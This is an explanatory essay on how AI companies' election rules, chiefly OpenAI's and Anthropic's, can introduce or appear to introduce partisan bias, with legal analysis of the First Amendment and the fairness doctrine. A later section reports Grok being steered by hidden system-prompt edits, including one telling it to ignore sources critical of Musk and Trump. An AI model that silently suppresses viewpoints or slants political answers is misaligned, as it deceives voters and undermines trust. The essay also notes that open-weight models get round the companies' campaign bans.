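# AI companies' election rules and the problem of partisan bias

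## What the companies' election rules say and where bias can enter

Campaigns, advocacy groups and voters use general-purpose AI systems to draft speeches, sort data and find out who is on the ballot. The companies that make these systems, including OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), decide for themselves which political work their products will help with, who may use them in a campaign, and how the products answer voters' questions. These companies are private, and rival campaigns in the same race may depend on the same one. This raises a concern long held about broadcasters and online platforms, that a company standing between candidates and voters can favour a party, deliberately or by accident, and can seem to favour one when it does not. The problem is how to constrain the company's rules so that neither happens.

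More people used Claude during the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 than during any earlier US election, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Anthropic often changes the rules that apply to these users. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, counted five versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, the newest taking effect nine days after the vote.

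### Two layers of control

A company controls political use of its AI in two ways. Its *usage policy* is a contract that sets out what customers may and may not do with the AI. Its *model behaviour rules* are the training aims and instructions that shape how the AI answers questions on any subject, including politics. A consultant who asks for a fake endorsement breaks the usage policy however the AI responds. A voter who asks for the arguments for and against rent control breaks no rule, and only the behaviour rules affect whether the AI makes a good case for both sides or just one.

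Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* applies to people on its own apps, to developers, to businesses that reach Claude through a cloud provider or reseller, and to the end users of whatever those businesses build. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes enforcement by automated classifiers, which are programs that scan conversations for signs of a violation, and by a threat intelligence team that investigates coordinated abuse. Anthropic may then warn a customer, slow or limit the account, suspend it or close it. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes similar enforcement through detection systems, teams of investigators, and restriction or loss of access.

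The companies' rules contain little about appeals. Anthropic gives an email address for reporting outputs that seem inaccurate, biased or harmful. It also lets some customers in cyber security and the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards, but lists no such programme for political work. OpenAI refers to "clear review processes" without describing them. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, the help-centre article that defines the company's campaign ban, includes a procedure for a suspended campaign to contest the decision. The companies may well hear complaints through ordinary customer support, but neither text promises a reason or a deadline, and a campaign that loses its account ten days before an election needs both.

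Behaviour rules apply to the model itself, so companies can't enforce them with penalties. During training, Anthropic rewards Claude for responses that fit a set of values, one of which is to give different political viewpoints equal depth, engagement and rigour. In conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer app, the company also adds a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, with explicit directions on political neutrality. A vendor that builds a campaign product on the underlying model gets the training but presumably writes its own prompt. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. Under it, ChatGPT should be objective by default, with the user in control, and should not hide relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge anyone. Because objectivity is only the default, a user can still get a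 one-sided speech by asking for one.

The two layers overlap when the model itself refuses a request that the contract forbids. In April 2026 Anthropic reported testing two models on 600 prompts. Half were harmful, such as attempts to get election misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign content. Claude Opus 4.7 handled all of them correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled 99.8%. Their scores fell to 94% and 90% in longer simulated conversations that imitated the step-by-step tactics of an influence operation. The models should therefore block most forbidden requests before an investigator looks at an account.

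### OpenAI: nothing in bulk

OpenAI's central term is *scaled campaign messaging*, meaning campaign content that someone produces or distributes in bulk for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. OpenAI bans both direct and implied advocacy of this kind for all users, whether or not they work for a campaign.

OpenAI lets campaigns use its products for internal memos and briefings, event logistics, summaries of polling and public records, coding, compliance, and data analysis for budgets or trends. They may also brainstorm slogans and draft speeches, scripts and talking points that a person will deliver. They may not produce campaign emails, texts, robocalls, social media posts or personalised ads, automate outreach, work out which individual should receive which message, or run a chatbot that talks to voters, donors or the press. Segmented messages are banned "even if a human reviews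 them before they are sent". The company also refuses political advertising on ChatGPT for this election cycle. OpenAI says these limits are meant to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt.

OpenAI's formal usage policies prohibit "political campaigning" without mentioning scale. In *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, Bernard (2026) noted in June that this is at odds with OpenAI's own election statement, which welcomes campaigns that want help with planning, translation and everyday writing. The help article resolves the contradiction by defining political campaigning as scaled campaign messaging. Under that definition, a manager who drafts a stump speech is not engaged in political campaigning, even though the work is campaigning in the ordinary sense.

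That probably settles what the company intends, but the permission is in a help page and the prohibition is in the policy. A cautious campaign lawyer who reads only the policy will tell the staff to avoid ChatGPT, while a less cautious lawyer at another campaign won't.

### Anthropic: from a blanket ban to a ban on deception

Anthropic's rules on political use were strict at first. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), in force from 15 September 2023, listed political campaigning and lobbying among the uses prohibited for businesses. This covered targeted campaigns to influence elections or referendums, as well as political advocacy generally. The list did not apply to individuals with personal accounts. Anthropic could respond to a breach with a warning, a change to the account's safety settings, or suspension.

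The next version applied the same rules to individuals as to businesses. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), effective 6 June 2024, barred everyone from using Claude to promote a candidate, party, issue or position, or to solicit votes, money or public support for a political entity. Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) presented this as a clearer definition of something the company had consistently prohibited. That is a fair enough description for businesses, but for individuals the ban was new and sweeping. Read literally, it meant a citizen could not get Claude's help with a letter to the local paper in favour of a school bond.

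According to Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), users complained that the company's blanket ban got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. From 15 September 2025, Anthropic narrowed the ban to uses that deceive, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. The targeting clause prohibited "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". The narrower ban applied throughout the 2026 midterm campaign.

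Anthropic published its current policy on 8 October 2026 and put it into force on 12 November. The targeting clause is gone, as Rijo found on comparing the two versions. What remains under the heading of democratic processes concerns honesty and disruption. Anthropic forbids:

- automated calls or messages to voters at scale that conceal their artificial origin
- content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate, campaign, election authority or news outlet
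- false or misleading information about candidates, parties, policies, voting procedures or election security
- interference with voting, counting or certification
- deception or intimidation meant to keep people from voting

A new section of Anthropic's usage policy on deceptive campaigns covers fake personas, hidden sponsorship and networks of sham news sites, whether the purpose is political or commercial. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that most of these rules already existed but were scattered, and that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had been using Claude to run such networks.

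The enforcement clause moved in the other direction. Under the 2025 text the company could act "if we learn that you have violated" the policy. It may now act "if we suspect that you may have violated" it. Rijo also points out that warnings and limits joined the list of penalties, so the company can act on less evidence but has gentler things to do. (Warnings are an old idea that came back. They were in the 2023 policy and missing from the 2024 one.)

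Anthropic's changes loosen some election rules and tighten others, and news reports each captured part of this. Shanklin (2026), in *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'*, reported for the technology site Engadget that the company was tightening its election policy ahead of the midterms, though only the announcement precedes them. PPC Land, the marketing trade site where Rijo writes, put the end of the targeting ban in its opening summary. An honest campaign may now do more with Claude than at any time since 2023, while a dishonest one faces a longer and more specific list of prohibitions. Both can lose access on suspicion.

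### The other companies

Other companies have published less. In Bernard's survey of June 2026, Google pointed to its search, advertising and YouTube rules against deception, but had little on what its Gemini models may create for a campaign. Its default search left AI-written answers out of election queries, while the Gemini app answered them. Meta's election statement dealt with labels on AI-made advertising and with influence campaigns on Facebook and Instagram, but not with safeguards for the company's own AI models. The licence terms for its Llama models do prohibit disinformation. Perplexity, an AI search company, bans all use for political campaigns. xAI, Elon Musk's company, had no clear election policy, and Bernard cites a report in the San Francisco Standard that its chatbot would readily endorse candidates.

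### One campaign, four requests

Suppose a candidate for the US Senate wants four things from an AI system: a draft speech, six versions of a fundraising email for six groups of supporters, a list of which voters should get which message, and a chatbot to answer the public's questions on the campaign's website. The table gives the most natural reading of each text.

| Request | OpenAI, late 2026 | Anthropic, June 2024 | Anthropic, September 2025 | Anthropic, since 12 November 2026 |
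|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech draft | Yes, if a person delivers it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Six segmented fundraising emails | No, even with human review | No | Unclear; depends on the data behind the segments | Yes, if honest about content and sender |
| List of who gets which message | No | No | No | No specific ban; privacy and surveillance limits apply |
| Public chatbot | No | No | Probably yes | Yes, if it discloses that it is an AI |

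Anthropic's 2023 policy would have prohibited the same things as the 2024 one if the campaign counted as a business. OpenAI's formal ban would prohibit all four requests, including the speech, if read without the help article.

Several cells in the table are less certain than they look. In September 2025 Anthropic still barred targeting based on individual data, so writing six emails for six broad groups (teachers, veterans, past donors) might have been allowed, but writing them for groups that a consultant had assembled from personal profiles would not have been. The same rules also barred systematic vote solicitation that could undermine election integrity, and Anthropic could have applied that to a chatbot that pressed thousands of visitors for their votes.

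The voter list is the hardest case under the current rules. No clause mentions campaign targeting any more, but Anthropic still prohibits inferring people's political opinions from biometric data, and scoring individuals on their social behaviour without notice or consent. Its section on surveillance also forbids targeting a person without consent by monitoring their online activities or associations, including by analysing data collected earlier. Anthropic presumably wrote that clause with police forces and stalkers in mind, but read literally, it could cover a list that a campaign built from voters' browsing histories or group memberships. A list built from party registration and past turnout looks safe. Most of what campaign data firms sell falls between those two, and a campaign would have to guess whether the rules allow it.

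The rules are unclear even for the emails. Automated messages sent to voters at scale must not conceal their artificial origin, but it is unclear whether an email counts as automated if Claude drafted it, a staffer edited it and ordinary mailing software sent it. Two Senate campaigns with the same plan could therefore get different answers from the same company, or expect to, and one of them might hold back.

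### How often the rules come into play

Before the midterms Anthropic measured how people in the United States were using Claude for politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives four shares from an analysis of 250,000 conversations on Claude.ai, which EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) dates to 21–27 September:

| Kind of conversation | Share of US conversations | Rough number in the sample |
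|---|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% | 14,400 |
| Elections or voting specifically | 0.51% | 1,300 |
| Requests for whom or what to vote for | 0.01% | 25 |
| Requests that broke the election rules | 0.002% | 5 |

The bottom two rows are based on a few conversations. EconoTimes reports that 0.01% was the upper end of the confidence interval for requests about how to vote, so the true share that week may well have been lower.

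It was also an ordinary week. Anthropic later reported that on Election Day itself, about 10% of US conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the share in September. Most people wanted information, but those asking about judicial races and ballot measures, where voters have little else to go on, were much more likely to want help weighing the options or deciding.

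Anthropic's broadest figure, 5.75%, depends heavily on what counts as politics. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, a separate analysis whose study window included the May primaries, found that politics made up about half a percent of US conversations, ranking next to home furnishing. Anthropic's figure includes people navigating government services or doing academic research on public policy, which may explain much of the gap. The September sample covers only the consumer app, so it would miss a consultant who runs a voter-contact product on Claude through a developer account. The five rule-breaking conversations are therefore very weak evidence of what professional campaigns do.

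### Where bias can enter

None of the rules above names a party, and all of them are *viewpoint neutral*, meaning they apply in the same way whatever political opinion someone expresses. This neutrality is useful, but it is far from a guarantee against bias, which can enter at four points.

Bias can first enter when a company drafts a rule. A rule with neutral wording can have an *unequal effect*, burdening one party or type of candidate more than another. OpenAI's ban on bulk messaging applies to every Senate candidate, but an incumbent with a paid digital team loses only a convenience, while a first-time challenger may lose the only digital help she could afford. The ban could instead hold back rich campaigns more, if they are the ones equipped to automate. Deciding which is right requires facts about campaigns that the text of the rule doesn't provide.

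Bias can enter when someone interprets a rule. OpenAI's ban extends to "implied" advocacy, so its staff must decide whether a mass email about abortion or gun rights that names no candidate amounts to an appeal to vote for one. Anthropic forbids misleading information about candidates, parties and policies, but much ordinary campaign rhetoric misleads some people. People tend to notice the other side's exaggerations. A reviewer with political convictions who is trying to be fair could still judge one party's attack lines deceptive and the other's merely forceful, and believe they were just applying the rule.

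Because violations are so rare, even an accurate classifier can flag many more innocent conversations than real violations. Anthropic's sample contained five violations in 250,000 conversations. A classifier that caught all five, with a hypothetical error rate of one in a thousand innocent conversations, would wrongly flag about 250, or fifty for each real violation. If the two parties' supporters used Claude equally often but one side's vocabulary set off false alarms twice as often, two thirds of the wrongly flagged conversations would come from that side, even if the rule was neutral and nobody involved was biased. Human investigators may clear most of these cases, but a policy that permits action on suspicion gives them less reason to finish investigating before the customer is affected.

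Finally, bias can enter through the model's own answers. The standard here is *even-handedness*, which means answering opposing political requests with equal depth, engagement and quality. Both companies test for this, and Anthropic's two spring models scored 95% and 96% on its own measure. But an AI can treat every viewpoint alike and still help some candidates more than others. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a warning that current chatbots probably benefit candidates who are louder in the local press and on social media, since their views are easier to find. The paper described a California voter who faced 61 candidates for governor, uploaded his ballot and had Claude suggest the ones closest to his values. A candidate with no coverage is unlikely to be suggested in such a case, whatever her party. In response, campaign strategists have begun publishing more material in formats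 that chatbots are more likely to draw on, such as bullet points. Anthropic's new rules forbid seeding the web with sources that misrepresent who wrote them, but campaigns can still publish as much of this material as they like under their own names.

The *appearance of bias* means that the public has reasonable grounds to suspect favouritism, whether or not there is any. Even a scrupulously fair company may look partisan because of its money, its disputes or the timing of its decisions. Conversely, a biased classifier may go unnoticed for years because no outsider sees its errors.

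AI companies give the public several reasons to suspect partisan bias. Each has an innocent explanation, but a hostile reader won't look for it. Fortune (2026) reported that rival super PACs, committees that can raise and spend without limit on elections, were competing in that year's races over how government should regulate AI. Leading the Future was on one side and Public First Action on the other, and Anthropic's interests aligned with Public First Action's. If one of these groups is spending to defeat a candidate, and the candidate's campaign then loses its account with an AI company on the same side, the candidate will not believe that a classifier was responsible. Anthropic also reserves the right to tailor its restrictions for certain government customers, and the party in power runs the government. Anthropic's October revision came out less than four weeks before an election.

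Careful neutrality does not reliably protect a company either. Bernard recalls that Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, and his wife, Priscilla Chan, made a politically neutral donation to support election infrastructure in 2020, and that Donald Trump later threatened Zuckerberg with jail over it. AI companies already face accusations from the right that their models lean against conservatives. If suspicion can survive any amount of good conduct, the word "reasonable" in the definition matters, and somebody has to judge what is reasonable.

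### Five positions and three disputes

People disagree about who that somebody should be. Some would leave the rules to the companies, arguing that a private firm may choose which political work it helps with and that government control of that choice would be worse. Others want a public duty of balance, modelled on the fairness doctrine, a former US rule that required broadcasters to cover controversial public issues and air opposing views on them. A narrower proposal is equal access for rival campaigns. It draws on the equal-time rule, which requires a US station that lets one candidate use its airtime to offer equal opportunities to rivals for the same office. Abstention would keep AI out of campaigning altogether, as Anthropic tried to do in 2024 and Perplexity still does. Independent review would let companies keep writing the rules but have outsiders examine them and the decisions made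 under them. This would go further than Anthropic's existing work with three outside groups on how its models handle free expression.

The choice among these depends largely on three disputed questions. The first is whether anyone can measure political bias in an AI system well enough to enforce a rule against it. If not, a duty of balance is hard to defend. The second is how much influence over voters is at stake. If it is slight, company discretion looks tolerable and heavier remedies look excessive. The third is who would capture the overseer. *Regulatory capture* means steering an overseer towards the interests of those it oversees, or of some other organised group, and away from the public's. Here the organised groups include the political parties, whose members would write any law and probably appoint whoever enforced it.

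## The case for leaving the rules to the companies

Those who would leave election rules to the companies compare them to newspapers. A newspaper decides which candidates to endorse, which letters to print and which advertisements to refuse, and few people want a legislature to overrule those decisions. On this view, an AI company makes the same kind of editorial judgment when it declines to write campaign emails or trains its model to present both sides of an argument. Customers can leave a company that judges badly for a rival, but they can't escape a bad state rule this way, because it binds every product.

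*AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) is the fullest recent statement of the position. Corbin Barthold wrote it at TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, and by September 2026 he was working for NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies. He asks readers to imagine the politician they trust least controlling a rule on AI output. One of his examples is a July 2025 executive order that requires the models the federal government uses to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and names diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma to keep out of them. Barthold thinks the order may be lawful because it covers only the government's own AI. If it covered every model, they would all have to follow one administration's idea of neutrality.

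Supporters of this view also cite the history of the fairness doctrine. In *First Amendment News 287*, Corn-Revere draws on his experience as a media lawyer and former chief counsel to a chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, the US broadcasting regulator. He recounts how, in the 1960s, the Democratic National Committee handled a secret fund that paid for monitors to demand response time from right-wing radio stations under the doctrine. The monitors concentrated on small rural stations that could not afford to fight the demands. Richard Nixon's aides later planned similar complaints against the television networks. Corn-Revere adds that no agency could reliably tell a post that a platform removed for its politics from one it removed for threats or lies. Making such distinctions would be even harder with AI, since most conversations are private and no two are quite alike.

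The history is good evidence that partisans will use a balance rule against their opponents. It is weaker evidence that the rule did more harm than the one-sided broadcasting it targeted, because Corn-Revere counts the abuses but does not estimate how much bias there was.

### From the newspaper to the news feed

The First Amendment restrains governments, so OpenAI does not violate anyone's constitutional rights when it refuses to write a campaign's emails. A law requiring OpenAI to write them might violate the company's own constitutional rights.

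The leading precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo* (1974). Pat Tornillo, who ran a teachers' association, was a candidate for the Florida House of Representatives when the Miami Herald criticised him in 1972. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo*, a Florida statute let criticised candidates require the newspaper to print their reply free of charge. The statute's wording was neutral, since candidates of any party could use it, and it removed no article from the paper. The Court still struck it down unanimously, because a compelled reply would replace the editor's judgment about what to print with the government's. Five years earlier, in *Red Lion*, the Court had rejected a similar argument from broadcasters because frequencies are scarce, but it made no such exception for newspapers.

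Later decisions applied the principle beyond newspapers. They held that California could not make a private utility put a consumer group's material in its customer newsletter, and that Massachusetts could not make the organisers of a Boston parade admit a gay and lesbian group, even though the organisers let in almost everyone else.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) then applied these cases to social media. Texas had barred large platforms from removing, demoting or labelling a post because of its viewpoint, and Florida had a similar law. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, reasoned that a platform creates its own expressive product when it selects and ranks other people's posts by its own standards. Texas openly wanted to correct the mix of viewpoints online. Kagan held that a state may not restrict private speech to advance "its own vision of ideological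 balance", and that the Texas law would fail even the more lenient of the usual constitutional tests.

For AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. The government may not force anyone engaged in expression to carry or alter a message for the sake of balance.
2. An AI company is engaged in expression when it decides what its model will say about politics and which political work it will do.
3. So the government may not impose a rule of political balance on AI companies.

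Fifty years of decisions support the principle about forced messages, but the most relevant part of *Moody* is slightly weaker as precedent. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the two laws covered, and Justice Samuel Alito dismissed the discussion of news feeds as "nonbinding dicta". AEI's *The Supreme Court's Rebuke of Government Manipulation of the Marketplace of Ideas* replies that at least five justices had sent a clear signal, which a lower court would take a risk in ignoring. A state might still try a different justification. EPIC's *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, from a privacy group that favours more regulation, points out that both Kagan and Alito left room for rules that promote competition or consumer choice.

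The new claim is that an AI company is engaged in expression. It covers both the model's answers and the company's contract terms, which are quite different.

### Is an AI's answer anyone's speech?

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI after her 14-year-old son took his own life following conversations with one of its characters. The company asked the court to dismiss the suit on free speech grounds. Judge Anne Conway refused in May 2025, writing that she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the output was speech. She did, however, let the company invoke its users' right to receive the output, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026) points out that the parties later settled, which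 left the question unresolved. A Georgia state court had been more open to treating chatbot output as expression, according to Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?*.

Conway relied on a question that Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised in a separate opinion in *Moody*, which the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy quotes. Barrett asked whether any human being makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and the model works out which posts those are. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* (2026) adds an argument from the AI researchers Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors that a language model stitches words together by probability, with no intent to communicate. On that view, a chatbot's output isn't speech if speech requires such intent.

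Barthold answers that Jackson Pollock didn't know where each drop of paint would land either. People at the company choose the training data, the objectives and the guardrails, and he thinks some human choice in that process is enough. He also puts more weight on readers' rights than on speakers' rights. Americans have a right to receive foreign propaganda and the works of dead philosophers, so he thinks they also have a right to receive what a chatbot writes, whoever its author is.

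The companies have a stronger legal case over answers about politics than the defendants had in *Garcia*. A chatbot character that improvises a romance with a teenager may say things that nobody at the company considered. But OpenAI and Anthropic have written down how their models should handle political disagreement, and they train the models to follow those rules. The rules look much like the community standards that the Court gave weight to in *Moody*.

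But the companies' descriptions of their models as neutral and responsive to the user could hurt them in court. The *Moody* majority declined to decide whether the First Amendment protects a feed that merely gives users what they seem to want, with no content standards behind it. Lower courts have since used that open question against Meta and TikTok, according to JOLT Digest. In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose went further and held that a platform's blocking of speech is protected but its recommending of speech is not, a ruling that Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) attacks. By that logic, a model's refusal to write an attack ad might have more protection than its summary of the candidates.

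More rulings are likely. A widow suing OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University is contesting the company's First Amendment defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

The right to receive information also settles less than Barthold suggests. It would help a voter whose state tried to censor a chatbot, but it does little for one whose chatbot company chooses to leave out one party's best argument, because the First Amendment doesn't bind the company. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2025), an essay on the law blog Balkinization, criticizes current doctrine on these grounds for giving speech rights to the owners of digital infrastructure and seldom to its users.

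### Is a usage policy speech?

The closest a court has come to this question was in a dispute over military use of Claude. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, both of which its usage policy prohibited. The Defense Department responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with every military contractor. Government lawyers told the court that the case was a contract dispute and that "no speech or expressive conduct is at issue."

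Judge Rita Lin disagreed in the *Anthropic v. DoW Summary Judgment Order* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on 27 August. She held that Anthropic was speaking when it defended its limits, both in public and in the negotiations, and that officials had punished it for doing so. The *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) from FIRE, EFF, the Cato Institute, Chamber of Progress and the First Amendment Lawyers Association had made a broader argument, that people at Anthropic wrote the usage policy and built the safeguards, so a demand to remove them is a demand to change the company's expression. Lin left open whether a company's choices about the use of its technology are themselves protected speech, as EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) acknowledges.

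The First Amendment clearly protects OpenAI when it argues for its ban on scaled campaign messaging. Whether it also protects the ban itself is undecided, and the answer may differ from clause to clause. Refusing to write attack ads resembles a newspaper's refusal to print them, while refusing to sort a voter file looks more like a software firm's terms of sale. Megan Iorio, a lawyer at EPIC, said at a September panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) that some of what AI developers do is expressive, a lot of it isn't, and it is hard to tell which is which. A company would therefore have a weaker constitutional defence against a law about which campaigns it must serve than against a law about what its model must say.

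### Can a refused campaign go elsewhere?

If one company turns a campaign away, the campaign can go to another. OpenAI won't let a Senate campaign mass-produce fundraising emails, but Anthropic's current rules allow it. Large customers can also switch quickly. After the government acted against Anthropic, one of the company's partners, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, moved a Food and Drug Administration project to a rival model. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. Few campaigns have the Pentagon's bargaining power, but they can subscribe to another chatbot cheaply.

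The market for voters' questions is far more concentrated. Similarweb, a firm that estimates web traffic, gave ChatGPT about two thirds of visits to chatbot sites in January 2026 and Google's Gemini about a fifth. ChatGPT's share had been close to nine tenths a year earlier, so its rivals are gaining. Even so, squaring those two shares and adding them, which is how US antitrust agencies gauge concentration, gives a score above 4,500. The agencies call a market highly concentrated at 1,800. (Visits to websites are a rough proxy. They leave out phone apps and the AI answers inside search engines.)

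Market concentration matters more for voters' questions because a biased answer usually harms someone other than the customer who asked. If ChatGPT gives a feeble account of a candidate's tax plan, she can cancel her own subscription, but she can't make the voters who asked switch, and they have no reason to because the answer looked fine to them. The competition argument is therefore fairly strong for usage policies, because a campaign that is refused service knows it has lost something, but much weaker for model behaviour rules.

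Users can detect a political slant when asked to look for it. In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had about 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 models to political questions, and both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in most of the models. An ordinary user has no second answer for comparison, so although she will notice a refusal, she probably won't notice that the model left out an argument.

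A refused campaign can also turn to *open-weight* models, whose files anyone can download and run. These include Meta's Llama models and the two gpt-oss models that OpenAI released in August 2025 under a standard open-source licence with no ban on campaigning. A campaign can use OpenAI's own technology, then, to write the segmented emails that OpenAI forbids in ChatGPT. It needs someone who can set up a server, and the gpt-oss models are weaker than OpenAI's best, but fundraising emails don't require the best. No company can suspend a copy that runs on the campaign's own machine, which makes an unfair suspension less damaging but helps a dishonest campaign just as much. Access to open-weight models doesn't change the answers that voters get from ChatGPT.

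### Grok and the owner's power to tilt

The obvious objection is that an owner who controls a model can tilt it whenever he likes. Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which is built into X, his social network, and its record in 2025 shows how little effort this takes:

- In February, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee, and the company removed it.
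- In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and started publishing its prompts.
- In July, xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Within days it was praising Hitler on X, and xAI deleted the line and apologised.
- Also in July, Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised a fix, and the next day's version named low birth rates.

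The New York Times, which reported the last of these episodes, asked successive versions of Grok 41 political questions. By 11 July, Grok's answers had moved right on more than half, mostly on government and the economy, and left on about a third, mostly on social issues. The owner didn't get everything he seemed to want, but he did change a chatbot's political answers overnight because he disliked one of them.

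xAI had no clear election policy when Bernard surveyed the industry, so a candidate who thought Grok was treating her unfairly during the primaries would have had no rule to cite.

The constitutional argument makes the objection harder to answer. In April 2026 xAI sued to block a Colorado law against discrimination by automated systems. According to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026), the company argues that the law forces developers to "embed the state's preferred views" in their models. xAI also argues that developing a model is an "expressive act", according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, and the Justice Department has joined the suit on xAI's side. If xAI is right, Musk's overnight fix has the same protection as an editor's decision to rewrite a headline, and the government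 can neither tilt a model itself nor stop an owner from doing so.

Defenders of company discretion reply that users and journalists caught the crude changes to Grok within hours or days, without a regulator or a subpoena, and that xAI reversed them. Barthold tells a similar story about Google in early 2024, when the public mocked Gemini's image generator for producing Asian Vikings and Black Nazis, and Google promptly changed course. Users could also switch chatbots if they disliked what they saw, or stay if they liked it. Barthold welcomes a future with AI models built for particular religious and political outlooks. On this view, a chatbot that everyone knows to be partisan would be no worse than a partisan newspaper.

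This reply works fairly well for crude changes, but those are the ones that get caught. The Times published its findings in September, more than seven weeks after the July version it tested. With the same delay, a similar shift in mid-October would be discovered after the election. There is also less evidence that users left Grok than that they could have. Many people use Grok because they are already on X, and leaving would mean giving up a habit or a social network because of answers they may never have compared with another chatbot's. Grok's small size probably limited the damage. It had a few per cent of chatbot visits in Similarweb's count, and the same quiet change to ChatGPT would reach many times as many voters.

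### Publish the rules, keep to them, give notice

Someone can oppose a balance rule and still support a lighter one that requires companies to publish their election rules, keep to them, and give notice before changing them. In *Robot Regulations*, Perritt recommends waiting to see how generative AI develops before regulating it. But he argues that if anyone does impose censorship of unpopular viewpoints on AI and the censorship survives in court, the blacklist should be public and open to comment. Publishing the rules also fits the case for leaving them to the companies, since customers can't punish a bad rule they have never seen.

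Companies could do all of this voluntarily. A law requiring it would be more likely to survive a court challenge than a balance rule, though not certain to. Under *Moody*, a court asks whether a duty to disclose would unduly burden the company's expression. The two appeals courts in that case had disagreed about laws that made platforms explain each removal to the user. One thought that explaining millions of decisions a day would be a crushing burden, and the other thought the platforms could expand their existing complaint systems. A duty to publish a few pages of election rules should be far easier to defend than a duty to explain every refusal. Even so, xAI is contesting a California law that requires only a high-level summary of training data, as Simpson (2026) describes in *xAI v. Bonta*.

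Publishing prompts has already proved useful. Because xAI began posting its prompts in May 2025, outsiders could see the line about politically incorrect claims appear in July and then disappear. But a prompt is only part of what shapes an answer, and a company can alter a model's politics in training without changing the published prompt. It can also publish a rule and apply it unevenly. The Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, so a promise to follow published rules has some legal force, but someone first has to discover the breach. A campaign that loses its account can't tell whether the company treated its opponent the same way, because it sees only its own case.

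Whether a company has given notice of its rules is easier to check. OpenAI's policy and its help article don't match, so a campaign can't be sure which rules it has had notice of. Anthropic did better with its October revision, which came with five weeks' notice, and no campaign had to change its practices in the last weeks of the race.

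## The case for a public duty of balance

If a company gives notice of rule changes, campaigns are not caught by surprise, but the company can still change its rules however it likes. Advocates of a public duty of balance object to that freedom. They argue that whoever controls a main channel of political information owes the public a fair hearing of opposing views, and that the law should require it. OpenAI and Anthropic already promise something close to this. But Anthropic has rewritten its political rules several times since 2023, and xAI changed Grok's political answers overnight, so voters have little reason to rely on a promise that a company can withdraw.

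Magarian's *Substantive Media Regulation in Three Dimensions* traces the argument to Jerome Barron, a law professor who wrote in 1967 that the mass media have obligations under the First Amendment as well as rights. Barron reasoned that private owners can suppress an idea as surely as a censor can, and that they have their own reasons to avoid whatever is new or heretical. On this view, the government may step in to keep the media open. This would fill a gap in the First Amendment, which binds only governments and so does not stop private owners from suppressing ideas.

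### How the fairness doctrine worked

American broadcasters worked under a duty of this kind for almost forty years. Broadcasting required a federal licence, and Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to grant licences only where doing so served the public interest. In the early 1940s the FCC rebuked the owner of a Boston station for urging listeners to vote for particular candidates, and in effect banned broadcasters from editorialising. *"Chilling" the Internet* (Hazlett and Sosa, 1998) recounts how the FCC reversed course in 1949 and told stations to cover controversial issues and present more than one side.

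The Congressional Research Service's *Fairness Doctrine* sets out the two duties in the 1949 policy:

1. A station had to give a reasonable share of its airtime to controversial issues of public importance.
2. In covering them, it had to give contrasting views a reasonable chance to be heard.

The second duty required a station to work out which opposing views mattered and who could best present them, even if no one had asked for airtime. If no sponsor would pay for the time, the station had to. The FCC applied the duties well beyond elections, including to the prospect of pay television and a nutritionist's advice about diet.

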